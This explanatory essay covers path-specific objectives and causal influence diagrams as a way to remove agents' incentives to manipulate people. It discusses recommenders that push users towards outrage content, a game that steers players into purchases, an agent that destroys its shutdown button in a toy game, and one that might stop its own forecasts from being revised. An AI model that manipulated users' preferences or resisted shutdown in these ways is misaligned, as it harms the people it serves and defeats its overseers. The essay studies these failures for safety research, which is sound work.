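# Why an agent with no incentive to manipulate people may still change their preferences

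## What does a path-specific objective tell an agent to ignore?

A path-specific objective scores an agent's actions by counting only some of the ways they affect the reward. The designer chooses a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its end, such as the preferences of the people it serves. An action then earns credit for what it achieves by other routes, but none for what it achieves by changing the protected part. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) introduced the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They took its main tool from causal statistics, which researchers, particularly in medicine, use to measure a treatment's effect along only some causal pathways.

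The usual example is a content recommender, the software that picks which posts a person sees on a social network. Its owner trains it to get clicks, hoping it will learn what each user likes. But the system can also get more clicks later by pushing users towards a few strong tastes, because such users are easier to predict than those with many weak ones. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on what happens when such a system learns from reward: "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Provoking strong emotion may also increase clicks, if it is easier to guess what an agitated person will click on.

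Fixing this by rewarding the agent when users have the right tastes would require someone to specify those tastes. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "subtle" when it is hard to specify a reward for it, and they give several reasons why it might be. There may be no defensible ranking of, say, political views, or it may be unethical to build one into software. Even where a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to describe it. The law may forbid the reward; for example, a trading system that deliberately moves the price of an asset may be committing market manipulation. Enforcement can fail, because an agent that can rewrite its own reward function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it. Designers sometimes also want a division of roles, much as a judge applies the law as it stands and ignores the political consequences.

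Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't solve the problem either. Clicks depend on users' preferences, so an agent rewarded only for clicks still has an incentive to change those preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues call a state *delicate* if it is both subtle and "manipulable", meaning that deliberate action can easily bring about harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. They propose removing the agent's reason to change a delicate state instead of specifying what that state ought to be. Someone still has to decide which parts of the world count as delicate, which they concede is a complicated ethical decision.

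### A graph with four nodes

The paper defines "a reason for moving it" precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, others are its utility (the quantity it maximizes), and the rest, called structure nodes, represent everything else in the model. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do, given its objective and its environment.

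A small version of the recommender needs four nodes:

- A, the action: which posts to show.
- Z, the delicate state: the user's preferences.
- S, the other state: how often the user comes back to the site.
- R, the reward: clicks.

The posts on offer affect clicks directly (A → R). Good recommendations bring the user back (A → S), and a user who comes back more often clicks more (S → R). Posts also shift the user's tastes (A → Z), as does spending more time on the site (S → Z), and those tastes affect clicks (Z → R).

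The arrows show what depends on what, but not how much. A structural causal model adds a function for every node except the action. Each function computes the node's value from its parents and a noise term, which represents all the factors outside the model. The action node gets its function when the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions given what the agent observes. The model is then complete, and one can run it forward.

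The operation do(Z = z) intervenes on the model by replacing the function for Z with the constant z. Everything downstream of Z changes accordingly, and everything upstream stays the same. This differs from selecting users who already have tastes z, because those users also differ from others in whatever gave them their tastes.

The definitions below also need the nested counterfactual, which Everitt and colleagues explain with political and apolitical posts. We first run the model with apolitical posts and record the user's resulting opinions. We then run it again with the same noise and the posts the policy actually chooses, but hold the user's opinions at the recorded value. The second run gives the number of clicks there would have been if the apolitical posts had affected only the user's opinions.

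### The test for an incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can affect its utility by influencing that variable. Formally, write 𝒰 for total utility and 𝒰 with the subscript Z<sub>a</sub> for the utility when Z behaves as if the action had been a, while everything else follows the agent's actual choice. The incentive over Z is present, given the agent's observations **pa**, if for every optimal policy π* there is some alternative action a for which

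$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Z_a} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,].$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study agents, describe the same condition in words. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy can affect the world only through Z, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes any difference to the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over Z.

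An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something only if controlling it would be useful and the agent is able to influence it. A recommender would benefit from controlling the opinions a user held before first visiting the site, but it has no instrumental control incentive over them because nothing it does now can change them.

Checking the inequality directly would require every function in the model, but Everitt and colleagues prove a simpler test that needs only the graph. A graph with a single decision admits the incentive over Z if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through Z to a utility node. Without such a path, either the action cannot affect Z or Z cannot affect the utility, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. If there is a path, let the action be either 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy the value of the node before it, and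 set everything off the path to 0. The best action is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If Z instead took the value it would have under action 0, the utility would fall to 0, so the incentive exists in at least one model with that graph.

A path in the graph shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it would be. The absence of a path is more useful to a designer because it rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are, provided that the graph is right.

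The four-node graph has two dangerous paths, A → Z → R and A → S → Z → R, so the recommender can have an incentive to control its users' preferences.

Calling this an intention to change them is a further step, which Farquhar and colleagues take. They say that an agent influences Z intentionally if it has an incentive over Z and influences Z. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from the incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would do better or worse if they gained control over the variable. The results below are about the incentive.

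### Cutting the arrows into the delicate state

A recommender has an incentive to influence users' opinions only if its posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect its objective. Carey and colleagues observe that little can be done about the first condition, because people's opinions will respond to what they read, so they suggest changing the objective. Instead of being rewarded for real clicks, the recommender would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward. To keep the effects of changed opinions out of the predictions, they suggest training the predictor on users who each saw only one post. They also warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for the protected one, since pursuing the proxy could lead to the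 same decisions.

Path-specific objectives generalize this idea. Farquhar and colleagues start from the path-specific effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. This effect compares a candidate action a with a default action ā, and lets the difference between them travel only along arrows the analyst has chosen. For every other arrow, the node at its head receives the input it would have had under the default.

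A path-specific objective is the effect of a candidate action on the agent's total utility along only certain paths in a causal diagram. To compute it, the designer must choose which arrows to keep, what the default action is, and what policy to assume for the agent's later actions. Assuming a policy for later actions reduces a long series of decisions to a single one, so the graphical test applies.

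The paper's main result, Proposition 1, covers agents that act over many steps. Each step t has its own preferences Z, other state S, action A and reward R, and each variable depends only on the most recent step.

1. *Cut.* From the present step onward, delete every arrow from an action to the next step's Z, and every arrow from S to the next step's Z. The second deletion matters because an action could otherwise reach preferences indirectly, by first changing S. The arrow from today's Z to tomorrow's Z stays, so preferences may still develop. The arrows out of Z also stay.
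2. *Test.* No directed path now leads from the action to any later Z. It follows that no path leads from the action through Z to the reward, and by the graphical test the cut graph admits no instrumental control incentive over Z.
3. *Fill in.* Each function that takes Z as an input still needs a value for it. By Pearl's definition, that value is what Z would have been under the default action.
4. *Score.* Apart from a constant, the objective is then the ordinary return with one substitution: the action is a, later actions follow the assumed policy π, and Z takes its course under ā. In symbols it is 𝒰 with the subscripts π, **Z**<sub>ā</sub> and a. The constant is the expected utility of the default action. Since it is the same for every candidate, it never changes which one comes out best.

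An agent that maximizes this score behaves as if the cut graph were the true one. We can therefore determine its incentives from the cut graph, even though every deleted arrow represents an effect that still exists in the world.

Suppose that a recommender must choose this week between a gardening post and an angry political one. The gardening post would get 3 clicks now and 5 next week, and would leave the user's tastes unchanged. The political post would get only 2 clicks now, but would give the user a taste for such material, leading to 9 clicks next week. Ordinary training would favour the political post, since it gets 11 clicks in total and the gardening post gets 8. A path-specific objective with the gardening post as the default instead counts next week's clicks as if the user's tastes had not changed, so both options get 5 for next week. The gardening post then scores 3 + 5 = 8 and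 the political post 2 + 5 = 7. Subtracting the default's total of 8 leaves 0 and −1, so the recommender chooses the gardening post.

Here the agent ignores only the part of an action's payoff that would come from changing the user's preferences. It still gains from knowing that this user likes gardening, because the arrow from Z to the clicks is intact. It can also keep building loyalty through good service, since S is not a delicate state.

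Experiments alone cannot identify these quantities for effects that span more than one time-step, because the next S passes on both effects that should count and effects that should not. Designers therefore compute the quantities in simulation, under further assumptions.

### Where the imagined preferences come from

The score needs a value for preferences that the agent did not influence, and no user log contains one. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to supply this value. Each gives a baseline, which is the course the delicate state is assumed to take when the agent's action is scored.

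The most principled option is the *policy baseline*. The designer picks a hypothetical policy that seems trustworthy, works out how Z would evolve if the agent followed it, and scores the agent's real action as if Z had evolved that way. In a recommender, the hypothetical policy might show posts at random. The method requires a simulation good enough to work out how the whole system, including its users, would have developed under that policy.

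Where that isn't possible, the designer can use a *state baseline*, which replaces the hypothetical policy with a rule for how Z changes from one step to the next. For example, the rule might be that a user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at each step. The designer has to know how preferences tend to drift by themselves, which is a lot to know, but doesn't have to specify what the agent would have been doing meanwhile.

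The crudest option is the *fixed state*, which freezes Z at a recorded value, such as the user's preferences at the start. It works if the designer can record that value and expects little natural change. The predicted-clicks scheme uses a fixed-state baseline because it rewards a recommender according to a frozen model of its users' original preferences. Some researchers have used a policy baseline, with the reward function as Z, to try to stop agents from tampering with their own reward functions. They score each agent with the reward function that would have existed if it had behaved differently.

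For all three, the imagined value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Otherwise there would again be a path from the action to Z, and the incentive would return. In the extreme case, a designer who sets Z to its actual response to the agent's current policy gets back the ordinary objective, along with its incentive.

A toy problem from the paper illustrates the fixed state. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. The agent can clear the way by barging the person into the water, which earns no reward in itself. An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and collects 10. A path-specific objective treats the person's position as the delicate state and fixes it at "on the path" for scoring. Barging then no longer clears the short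 way in the scoring, so the short way is worth 0 and the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent observes this and takes the short way. It does the same after pushing the person in by accident, which can happen in a version where one action in ten is random. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to the world as it is without having changed it for its own benefit. But the person is still in the river, and this does not lower the agent's score.

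That indifference distinguishes the method from an impact penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the agent's score for moving a variable away from a baseline. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), summarizes the penalty as "(Try to) avoid change" and the path-specific objective as "Don't try to change". An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to hold preferences steady.

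Farquhar and colleagues prove that a path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive over the delicate state, but they note that an optimal policy "may still systematically affect" that state as a side effect of pursuing something else. The proof doesn't cover such side effects because the definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes them. The broader term *impact incentive* includes them. Whether they do harm depends on whether the delicate state is *stable*, meaning unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't aimed at it.

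Suppose the angry political post in the invented recommender gets 4 clicks this week instead of 2, and nothing else changes. Its score rises to 4 + 5 = 9, against 8 for the gardening post, so the agent shows it because of this week's clicks alone. The user's tastes then shift exactly as they would have under ordinary training.

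## Why can preferences change when the agent has no motive to change them?

The recommender that shows the angry post for one extra click is following its path-specific objective correctly. That objective uses the same baseline for the user's preferences, Z, whichever action the agent takes, so two actions that differ only in their real effect on Z get the same score, even if one leaves the user's tastes alone and the other transforms them. If one of them also gains even slightly more elsewhere, the agent chooses it.

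### What one click can decide

Suppose a recommender can show either a plain item or an outrage item. The plain item gets 5 clicks now and 5 later. The outrage item gets 4 now and shifts the user's tastes, which leads to 9 clicks later. An ordinary agent adds up the real clicks and shows the outrage item, because it gets 13 in total and the plain item gets 10. A path-specific agent with the plain item as its default counts later clicks as if the user had been shown the plain item. It therefore counts 5 later clicks for both items and shows the plain one, which totals 10 against 9 for the outrage item.

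The result changes if the outrage item earns slightly more at once:

| Outrage item's clicks now | Ordinary score (plain / outrage) | Path-specific score (plain / outrage) | What the path-specific agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 / 13 | 10 / 9 | plain |
| 5 | 10 / 14 | 10 / 10 | either |
| 6 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 11 | outrage |

At 6 clicks, the path-specific agent picks the outrage item, 11 to 10, and the user's tastes shift just as they would have under ordinary training. At 5, the items tie and nothing in the objective protects the user, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.

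More generally, suppose the plain item earns p clicks now, the outrage item earns q, and the shift in tastes adds g later clicks. The ordinary agent shows the outrage item when q + g > p, and the path-specific agent shows it when q > p. If g is positive, the agents disagree only when q is between p − g and p, which is between 1 and 5 in this example. In that range, the path-specific objective protects the user, because only the ordinary agent shows the outrage item. Both agents show the plain item when q is below that range and the outrage item when q is above it.

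The size of the shift doesn't appear in the second inequality, so a path-specific agent will accept a drastic change in someone's tastes as readily as a mild one to gain a single click.

An instrumental control incentive can be a reason to preserve a user's preferences as well as a reason to change them, and the path-specific objective removes both. Suppose the plain item earns 5 clicks now and 5 later, while the outrage item earns 6 now but gives the user a taste for material the site rarely carries, so that later clicks fall to 2. The ordinary agent shows the plain item, because it expects 10 clicks in total from that item and only 8 from the outrage item. The path-specific agent calculates later clicks as if the user's tastes had not changed, so it counts 11 for the outrage item and shows that instead.

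Small margins can also grow. Suppose the designer restarts the baseline at each decision from the user's current tastes. After the first shift, the outrage item earns 9 clicks immediately, while the plain item earns at most 5, so the margin has grown from one click to at least four. The agent didn't plan this. It responds to the user's current tastes, which its previous choice changed.

A similar threshold appears over longer horizons. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticized the predicted-clicks scheme, which rewards a recommender for the clicks users would make if they kept their original opinions. A commenter on their post imagined a site with five posts in a row, each linking to the next. Users follow a link to a cat post half the time. They follow the first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but those who follow it change their minds about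 pandas and follow every later panda link.

Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average (0.4 × 5), while five cat posts bring about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that assumes unchanged opinions expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats. The commenter concluded that the scheme makes the agent "under-invest" in manipulating opinion. This is a benefit, but it depends on the click probabilities. If users followed the first panda link 51% of the time instead of 40%, the agent would expect about 1.00 clicks from pandas and would show them, and the users who clicked would change their minds.

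The commenter also pointed out that an agent can choose only among the posts it has. If every available post changes opinions, an agent that has to show one will change opinions, however it scores the posts.

### Impact incentives

Everitt and colleagues' test for instrumental control incentives doesn't detect preference changes that the agent has no motive to cause, because it covers only influence that helps the agent. The definition of an impact incentive instead compares what happens to a variable under optimal behaviour with what would have happened under some other policy.

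Let **W** be the variables of interest and π′ the policy used for comparison. Choose a measure of distance δ and a positive threshold c. There is an impact incentive on **W** if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta(\mathbf{W}_{\pi},\, \mathbf{W}_{\pi'})\,\big] > c,$$

where both runs of the model use the same noise. In other words, an agent can't behave optimally without moving **W** more than a certain distance, on average, from where the comparison policy would have left it. The definition doesn't ask whether the agent gains anything from the movement. It doesn't ask whether the movement is bad, either: a user who discovers a love of gardening through the site has changed too.

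In the example, let Z be 0 if the user's tastes stay the same and 1 if they shift. The comparison policy shows the plain item, and the threshold is one half. If the outrage item gets 6 clicks now, the only optimal policy shows it, which moves Z by 1, so there is an impact incentive. If it gets 4, the only optimal policy shows the plain item, so there is no impact incentive. If it gets 5, both policies are optimal, and there is still no impact incentive because one of them keeps Z at 0. But an agent that breaks ties with a coin flip would still shift the tastes of half its users. When there is no impact incentive, the agent can do its best without moving Z by more than the threshold, but it may still move Z further.

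Impact incentives also have a graphical test. A diagram with a single decision admits an impact incentive on **W** if and only if the decision has a directed path to some variable in **W** and a directed path to some utility node. These can be separate paths, whereas the control test requires one path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Any variable that passes the control test therefore passes the impact test, but many variables pass only the impact test.

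To prove this, first suppose one of the paths is missing. If the decision can't affect **W**, then **W** has the same value under every policy, so the distance is always zero. If the decision can't affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including the comparison policy, which gives a distance of zero. For the other direction, suppose both paths exist. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and copy its value along one path to the utility and along the other to a variable in **W**. Every optimal policy chooses 1, which sets that variable to 1. A comparison policy that always chooses 0 leaves the variable at 0, so every optimal policy changes it.

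To apply the test to a path-specific agent, we have to draw Z twice, because the cut graph describes only the agent's score and contains no path from the action to Z. One copy represents the hypothetical preferences, which affect the score but can't be affected by the action. The other represents the user's real preferences, which the action does affect but which don't affect the score. Because the action has separate paths to the score and to the real preferences, the graph admits an impact incentive on those preferences but no instrumental control incentive.

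The impact test has limited use because it is hard to fail. A designer can eliminate a control incentive by changing the objective so that it no longer depends on Z, but an impact incentive remains possible as long as the agent's choices affect both its score and the user's preferences. To rule it out, the designer would need posts that can't influence anyone's preferences, or an objective that doesn't depend on which posts the agent shows. For a working recommender, the graph can show only that a systematic side effect is possible, and whether it occurs depends on the numerical values in the model.

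Other methods that rely on the control test have the same gap. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method that rewards an agent for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's approval of that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a control incentive over all later states and rewards. *MONA* uses the graphical test to prove that its agent has a control incentive only over the state and rewards that its present action immediately produces. That action still affects later states, so the proof does not rule out systematic side effects on them.

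Whether an effect is a means or a side effect can even depend on how someone draws the graph. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a system trained by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose its action affects the next state, and the next state affects the reward. If we treat the whole system as an agent maximizing reward, it has an instrumental control incentive over the next state. But we could also treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, and the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends only on the present state and the action, so the graph no longer has a path from the action to utility through the next state, and the effect on that state counts as a side effect.

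Both graphs describe the same system with the same behaviour. Its influence on the next state can be finely tuned to increase reward, even though the second graph shows no incentive to influence that state. A recommender's graph has to include how the system learned its estimates as well as what it maximizes now, or it may leave out a motive.

### When clicks and changed tastes go together

Farquhar and colleagues, drawing on Armstrong and Gorman, warn that an agent might systematically influence a delicate state that has *mutual information* with its utility, even if it has no incentive to control that state. Over thousands of posts, small systematic nudges to a user's preferences could add up, whereas nudges that were as likely to push one way as the other would mostly cancel out.

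Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Suppose a recommender shows the plain and outrage items equally often, and the plain item earns 5 immediate clicks while the outrage item earns 6. Anyone who sees the immediate clicks can tell whether the user's tastes shifted, because only the outrage item shifts them. The mutual information between the clicks and the shift is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no fact. If the outrage item also earns 5 immediate clicks, seeing them doesn't help anyone tell whether the user's tastes shifted, and the mutual information is zero.

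If the outrage item earns 4 clicks, however, the mutual information is still one bit, but an agent that maximizes its path-specific score avoids the shift. Mutual information therefore shows that tastes and clicks are connected, but not whether an agent pursuing clicks will cause the shift or avoid it. That depends on whether the posts that score best through the permitted paths tend to be the ones that change people.

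Even a modest correlation between clicks and influence can have a large effect if the agent is good at finding the most clickable posts. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 posts that vary in how many immediate clicks they get and how far they push users towards some political view. Half push towards the view and half push away from it, so the average push is zero. Both quantities follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The most clickable post will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in clicks. Its expected push is 0.3 times that, or nearly one standard deviation towards the view.

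Suppose this happens 100 times with new posts, and the pushes simply add up. A recommender that picked posts at random would leave the typical user within about 10 standard deviations of where they started, in no particular direction. One that picked the most clickable post each time would move users about 97 standard deviations in the same direction. It would do so because clickability is correlated with changing users' political views, even though it never used those views to get clicks. Larger catalogues and better predictions make the push stronger because they let the recommender find more extreme posts.

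Real pushes won't add up as neatly as in the calculation, since people may stop responding or resist. But the calculation shows why influence without a motive need not be random.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the correlation has an obvious source. Suppose the content that most interests a person, given their current view of the world, would also radicalize them. An agent that ignores any benefit from radicalizing people will still show the person this content, because they want to click on it even before it changes them. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them as an important subject for future work.

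This case is difficult because the agent is learning what people like and providing it, as its designers intended. The path-specific objective is designed to allow this. Replacing future preferences with a baseline doesn't help, since the item scores highest on the preferences the person already has.

Removing the motive arguably still makes a large difference. An ordinary recommender gains from every new way of changing people that makes them click more, so a better model of human psychology gives it more ways to manipulate them. A path-specific recommender gains nothing from knowing how to change tastes, and it won't give up other clicks to change them. The strength of this argument depends on how often showing posts that change people would mean losing immediate clicks. If it usually would, the path-specific objective prevents most of the harm, but it prevents very little if the most attractive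 posts are also the ones that change people most.

### When something else stands in for preferences

An agent may also have an incentive to control a variable that its designers left unprotected. This variable can act as a proxy for the protected one, because pursuing either may lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose the outrage item that earns only 4 clicks now also brings the user back to the site more often, so that they would click 7 times later instead of 5 even if their tastes stayed the same. The path-specific agent then prefers the outrage item, by 11 clicks to 10. It has an instrumental control incentive over the number of visits, which its designers chose not to protect, but not over the user's tastes. Yet it shows the same item as an agent that set out to change those tastes, and they shift either way. Someone who could see only the agent's choices couldn't tell which incentive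 was responsible.

Here the agent's model of the user is correct. Armstrong and Gorman describe a further problem, in which the agent learns a model that fits all its data but under which the agent still gets credit for changing the protected variable.

Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game in which software chooses a new player's first opponent and tries to get the player to spend money. It can pick a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the loss on the weapon, and buys one. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for an algorithm of this kind. The designers could remove the software's incentive to distort the player's opinion of the weapons by rewarding it for the purchases the player *would* make if they still ranked the weapons as they originally did, everything else being equal.

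In the first version of the example, the software chooses between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but seeing the flashy sword also leads the player to overrate it. If the original ranking is put back, the software predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match. The method works here because the software has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

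The second version replaces the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. The mace is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently, so a player who watches an opponent fight with one starts to learn how. The match now changes both the player's ranking of the weapons, R, and their knowledge of how to play, K. To score the match properly, the software has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original ranking. Its data contains no such player, because everyone who fought the mace-wielder both learned about maces and came to overrate them.

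Players may buy the mace because they rank it highly or because they have learned how to use it, and this data fits both explanations equally well. If the software's model relies on the ranking, restoring the original ranking removes the predicted purchase and the method works as intended. If the model instead uses knowledge as a proxy for the ranking, restoring the ranking doesn't change the prediction that the player will buy the mace. The software then chooses the opponent who carries one, as it would have done under the original objective.

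The same difficulty is visible in the formula for the modified objective. Write *m* for the choice of match, r₀ for the player's original ranking, and 𝒰<sub>c</sub> for the purchases that the software is rewarded for. The modified objective sets

$$P(\mathcal{U}_c = u \mid m, R_0 = r_0) = P(\mathcal{U} = u \mid m, R = r_0).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of spending u after match m *among players whose ranking afterwards is r₀*. After a match against the mace, no player has that ranking. This probability is therefore undefined in the data, and the software's prediction depends on how its model extrapolates.

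More varied data would help, but Armstrong and Gorman doubt it would solve the problem. Some players might see the mace used and keep their original ranking, but they would probably be unusual. One might be an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The software would then choose everyone's opponents based on what that artist did.

Armstrong and Gorman also expect a bias towards the old behaviour. In the data, the kinds of knowledge that players gain from manipulative matches are correlated with high spending, and a learned model will tend to pick up that correlation. Designers can construct cases in which restoring the original ranking cancels the bias completely, but Armstrong and Gorman see no general reason to expect this. They predict that in realistic cases the manipulation will continue, the software's behaviour will become unpredictable,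 or both.

The mace and the outrage item that wins with 6 immediate clicks are therefore different failures. With the outrage item, the agent computes its score correctly, and the score permits the harm. With the mace, the agent computes the wrong score, which includes, through K, some of the benefit of changing the player's mind. Farquhar and colleagues' proof that the incentive disappears applies to the correct score, but it doesn't guarantee that a system trained on ordinary data will learn that score.

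The two failures also explain a disagreement in the comments on the post. One of the researchers behind the incentive framework agreed that an agent might influence a variable as a side effect without a control incentive over it. Armstrong replied that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because shared information can lead an agent to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researchers had by then renamed the "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive". *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021) says the new name emphasizes control as an instrumental goal, as opposed to control that arises as a side effect or through mutual information. The name is clearer, but it doesn't address Armstrong's reply, because to predict what a system will do, a designer still has to find out what its model learned.

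The commenter with the panda example thought it would be hard for a real recommender to learn a user's original opinions. One person's click history is too short, so the system has to group similar users and pool their data. This makes it hard to separate what people thought before they saw the suggested posts from what they thought afterwards. Carey and colleagues suggested training on users who each saw only one post, which would avoid this problem but leave much less data and might make the recommendations much worse.

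The same commenter objected that the designers in the mace example could take the obvious step of protecting the player's knowledge as well as their ranking. The software would then predict purchases as if the match had changed neither. But it could still increase purchases in other ways. For example, it could pick an opponent who is sure to win and steal everything the player owns, so that the player has to buy replacements. The designers could protect the player's possessions too, and then whatever else the software exploited next, but each protection would make it less able to increase purchases, which is its purpose. If the designers want to weaken that ability, the commenter suggested, it would be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

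## What goes wrong when an agent plans for people it has not influenced?

A path-specific agent works out what each action would achieve if it left people unchanged. But its actions do change people, who may then respond very differently than the agent predicted. The agent can therefore choose an action that turns out badly even by its ordinary reward, which depends on what really happens.

A forerunner of the method had the same problem. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized Chris Olah's idea for making an agent maximize a quantity while ignoring its effect on that quantity through one channel. Taylor's example is a program that could earn more reward by rewriting the code that determines its reward.

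Let A be the agent's action, B the channel it should ignore, C the outcome and U(C) the outcome's value. The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions. Taylor's rule uses two of these distributions. An action A drawn from d determines B, and a separate action A′ drawn from d′ has all the other effects:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

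A distribution d is optimal if, when d determines B, no distribution d′ scores higher than d. At least one optimal distribution always exists, though it may be a random mixture of actions. The baseline for B is therefore the agent's own usual behaviour, and no designer has to pick a default.

This makes the agent's forecast of B correct on average, but the agent treats B as unrelated to the particular action it takes. One commenter gave a simple example of how much that can matter. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent scores 1 if the two numbers differ. They never do, so the real score is always 0. Under Taylor's rule, the agent picks each number half the time, treats the opponent's number as a separate coin flip, and expects to score 0.5. It correctly predicts how often the opponent plays each number but ignores that the opponent's number always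 matches its own.

The same thing happens in a game that Taylor uses to explain the rule. An agent makes paperclips, and a human can press a button to shut it down. The score depends on both the action and the button:

| Action | Does anyone really press the button? | Score with the button pressed | Score with it unpressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes, the agent | 5 | 0 |
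| Make 10 paperclips | yes, the human | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | no | 0 | 9 |

No single action is optimal under the rule. If the agent always makes 10 paperclips, the human always presses the button, and the agent would then score more by shutting down at once. If it always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and it would score more by making paperclips. The solution is to do each half the time. The agent then assumes the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, whichever action it takes, and expects a score of 5. Its real score is 0 every time, because the human presses the button exactly when the agent makes paperclips.

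The rule does remove the motive it was meant to remove. Destroying the button would actually earn 9, more than any other action, but the agent doesn't do it because, assuming an even chance of a press, it values that action at only 4.5. A commenter calculated that in a longer game, where the human presses the button after the eighth paperclip, the agent would expect about 5.6 but get about 1.1.

A recommender following this rule could have an exact count of its angry users and still be wrong about the users it has just shown an angry post. Taylor also warned that B would be hard to define precisely in any practical application.

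### Evidence the agent ignores

Another commenter showed that the agent can also ignore useful evidence about things it did nothing to cause. Suppose someone will press a button only if a fair coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before it makes either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 10 if the person presses the button, a staple is worth 8 if they don't, and any other outcome is worth nothing. An agent that made paperclips on heads and staples on tails would average 9. Under a version of Taylor's rule that applies to whole policies, the agent still treats a press as 50% likely after seeing the coin. It therefore values paperclips at 5 and staples at 4, so it always makes paperclips and averages 5.

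Commenters disagreed about whether this was a fault. One thought the rule should work this way, since the coin matters only through the button, which the agent is supposed to ignore. The reply was that designers want an agent that responds to signs of what people are about to do without trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues' policy and state baselines come closer to this because they start from what the agent currently observes. For example, if a user has plainly begun to lose interest in football, the baseline can include that.

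*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's proposal, suggested working out B from a distribution over actions chosen in advance, instead of from the agent's own behaviour. This is close to a policy baseline. The main objection in the comments was that the agent would then plan for people who are responding to things it doesn't do. Suppose the chosen distribution is to act at random, and nobody would bother to shut down an agent that did so. The real agent would be confident that nobody was going to press the shutdown button and wouldn't check whether anyone had, even though it may be doing something alarming. Similarly, a recommender with random posts as its baseline plans for people who have been seeing random posts.

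*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to produce such confidence deliberately and calls it "effective disbelief". An agent that believes a coin cannot land heads will bet on tails at any odds.

One proposed repair was to update the forecast after every step, so that the agent would take account of everything it had already done and ignore only the effect of the action it was considering. Once it had done something that might make people press the button, it would start watching the button, even if it had not expected to. A commenter worried that such an agent would have an incentive to change how it updates. At each step it treats its current forecast of B as correct and unaffected by its actions, so it would treat any later revision as a mistake. If it could modify itself, it might prevent the forecast from ever being revised again.

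A comment from three years later described a more unusual failure. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to press the button if the ticket loses. In every future where the button stays unpressed, the ticket has won. If the agent forecasts an even chance that the button stays unpressed, and its actions can't change that forecast, then it values the ticket at no less than half the jackpot, however unlikely a win really is. This happens because the reply's rule uses probabilities conditional on the button being unpressed. Taylor's rule and path-specific objectives avoid this failure because they set the protected variable by intervention, which gives the agent no evidence about whether the ticket won.

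### A user who has stopped checking

The prediction here is wrong by design, whereas engineers usually try to fix a wrong prediction with more data. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a family of safety mechanisms for hypothetical future systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The designer builds a "planning world" that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent finds the action that would do best in the planning world and performs it in the real world. Holtman, who also devised the panda example, counts the predicted-clicks recommender as an agent of this kind.

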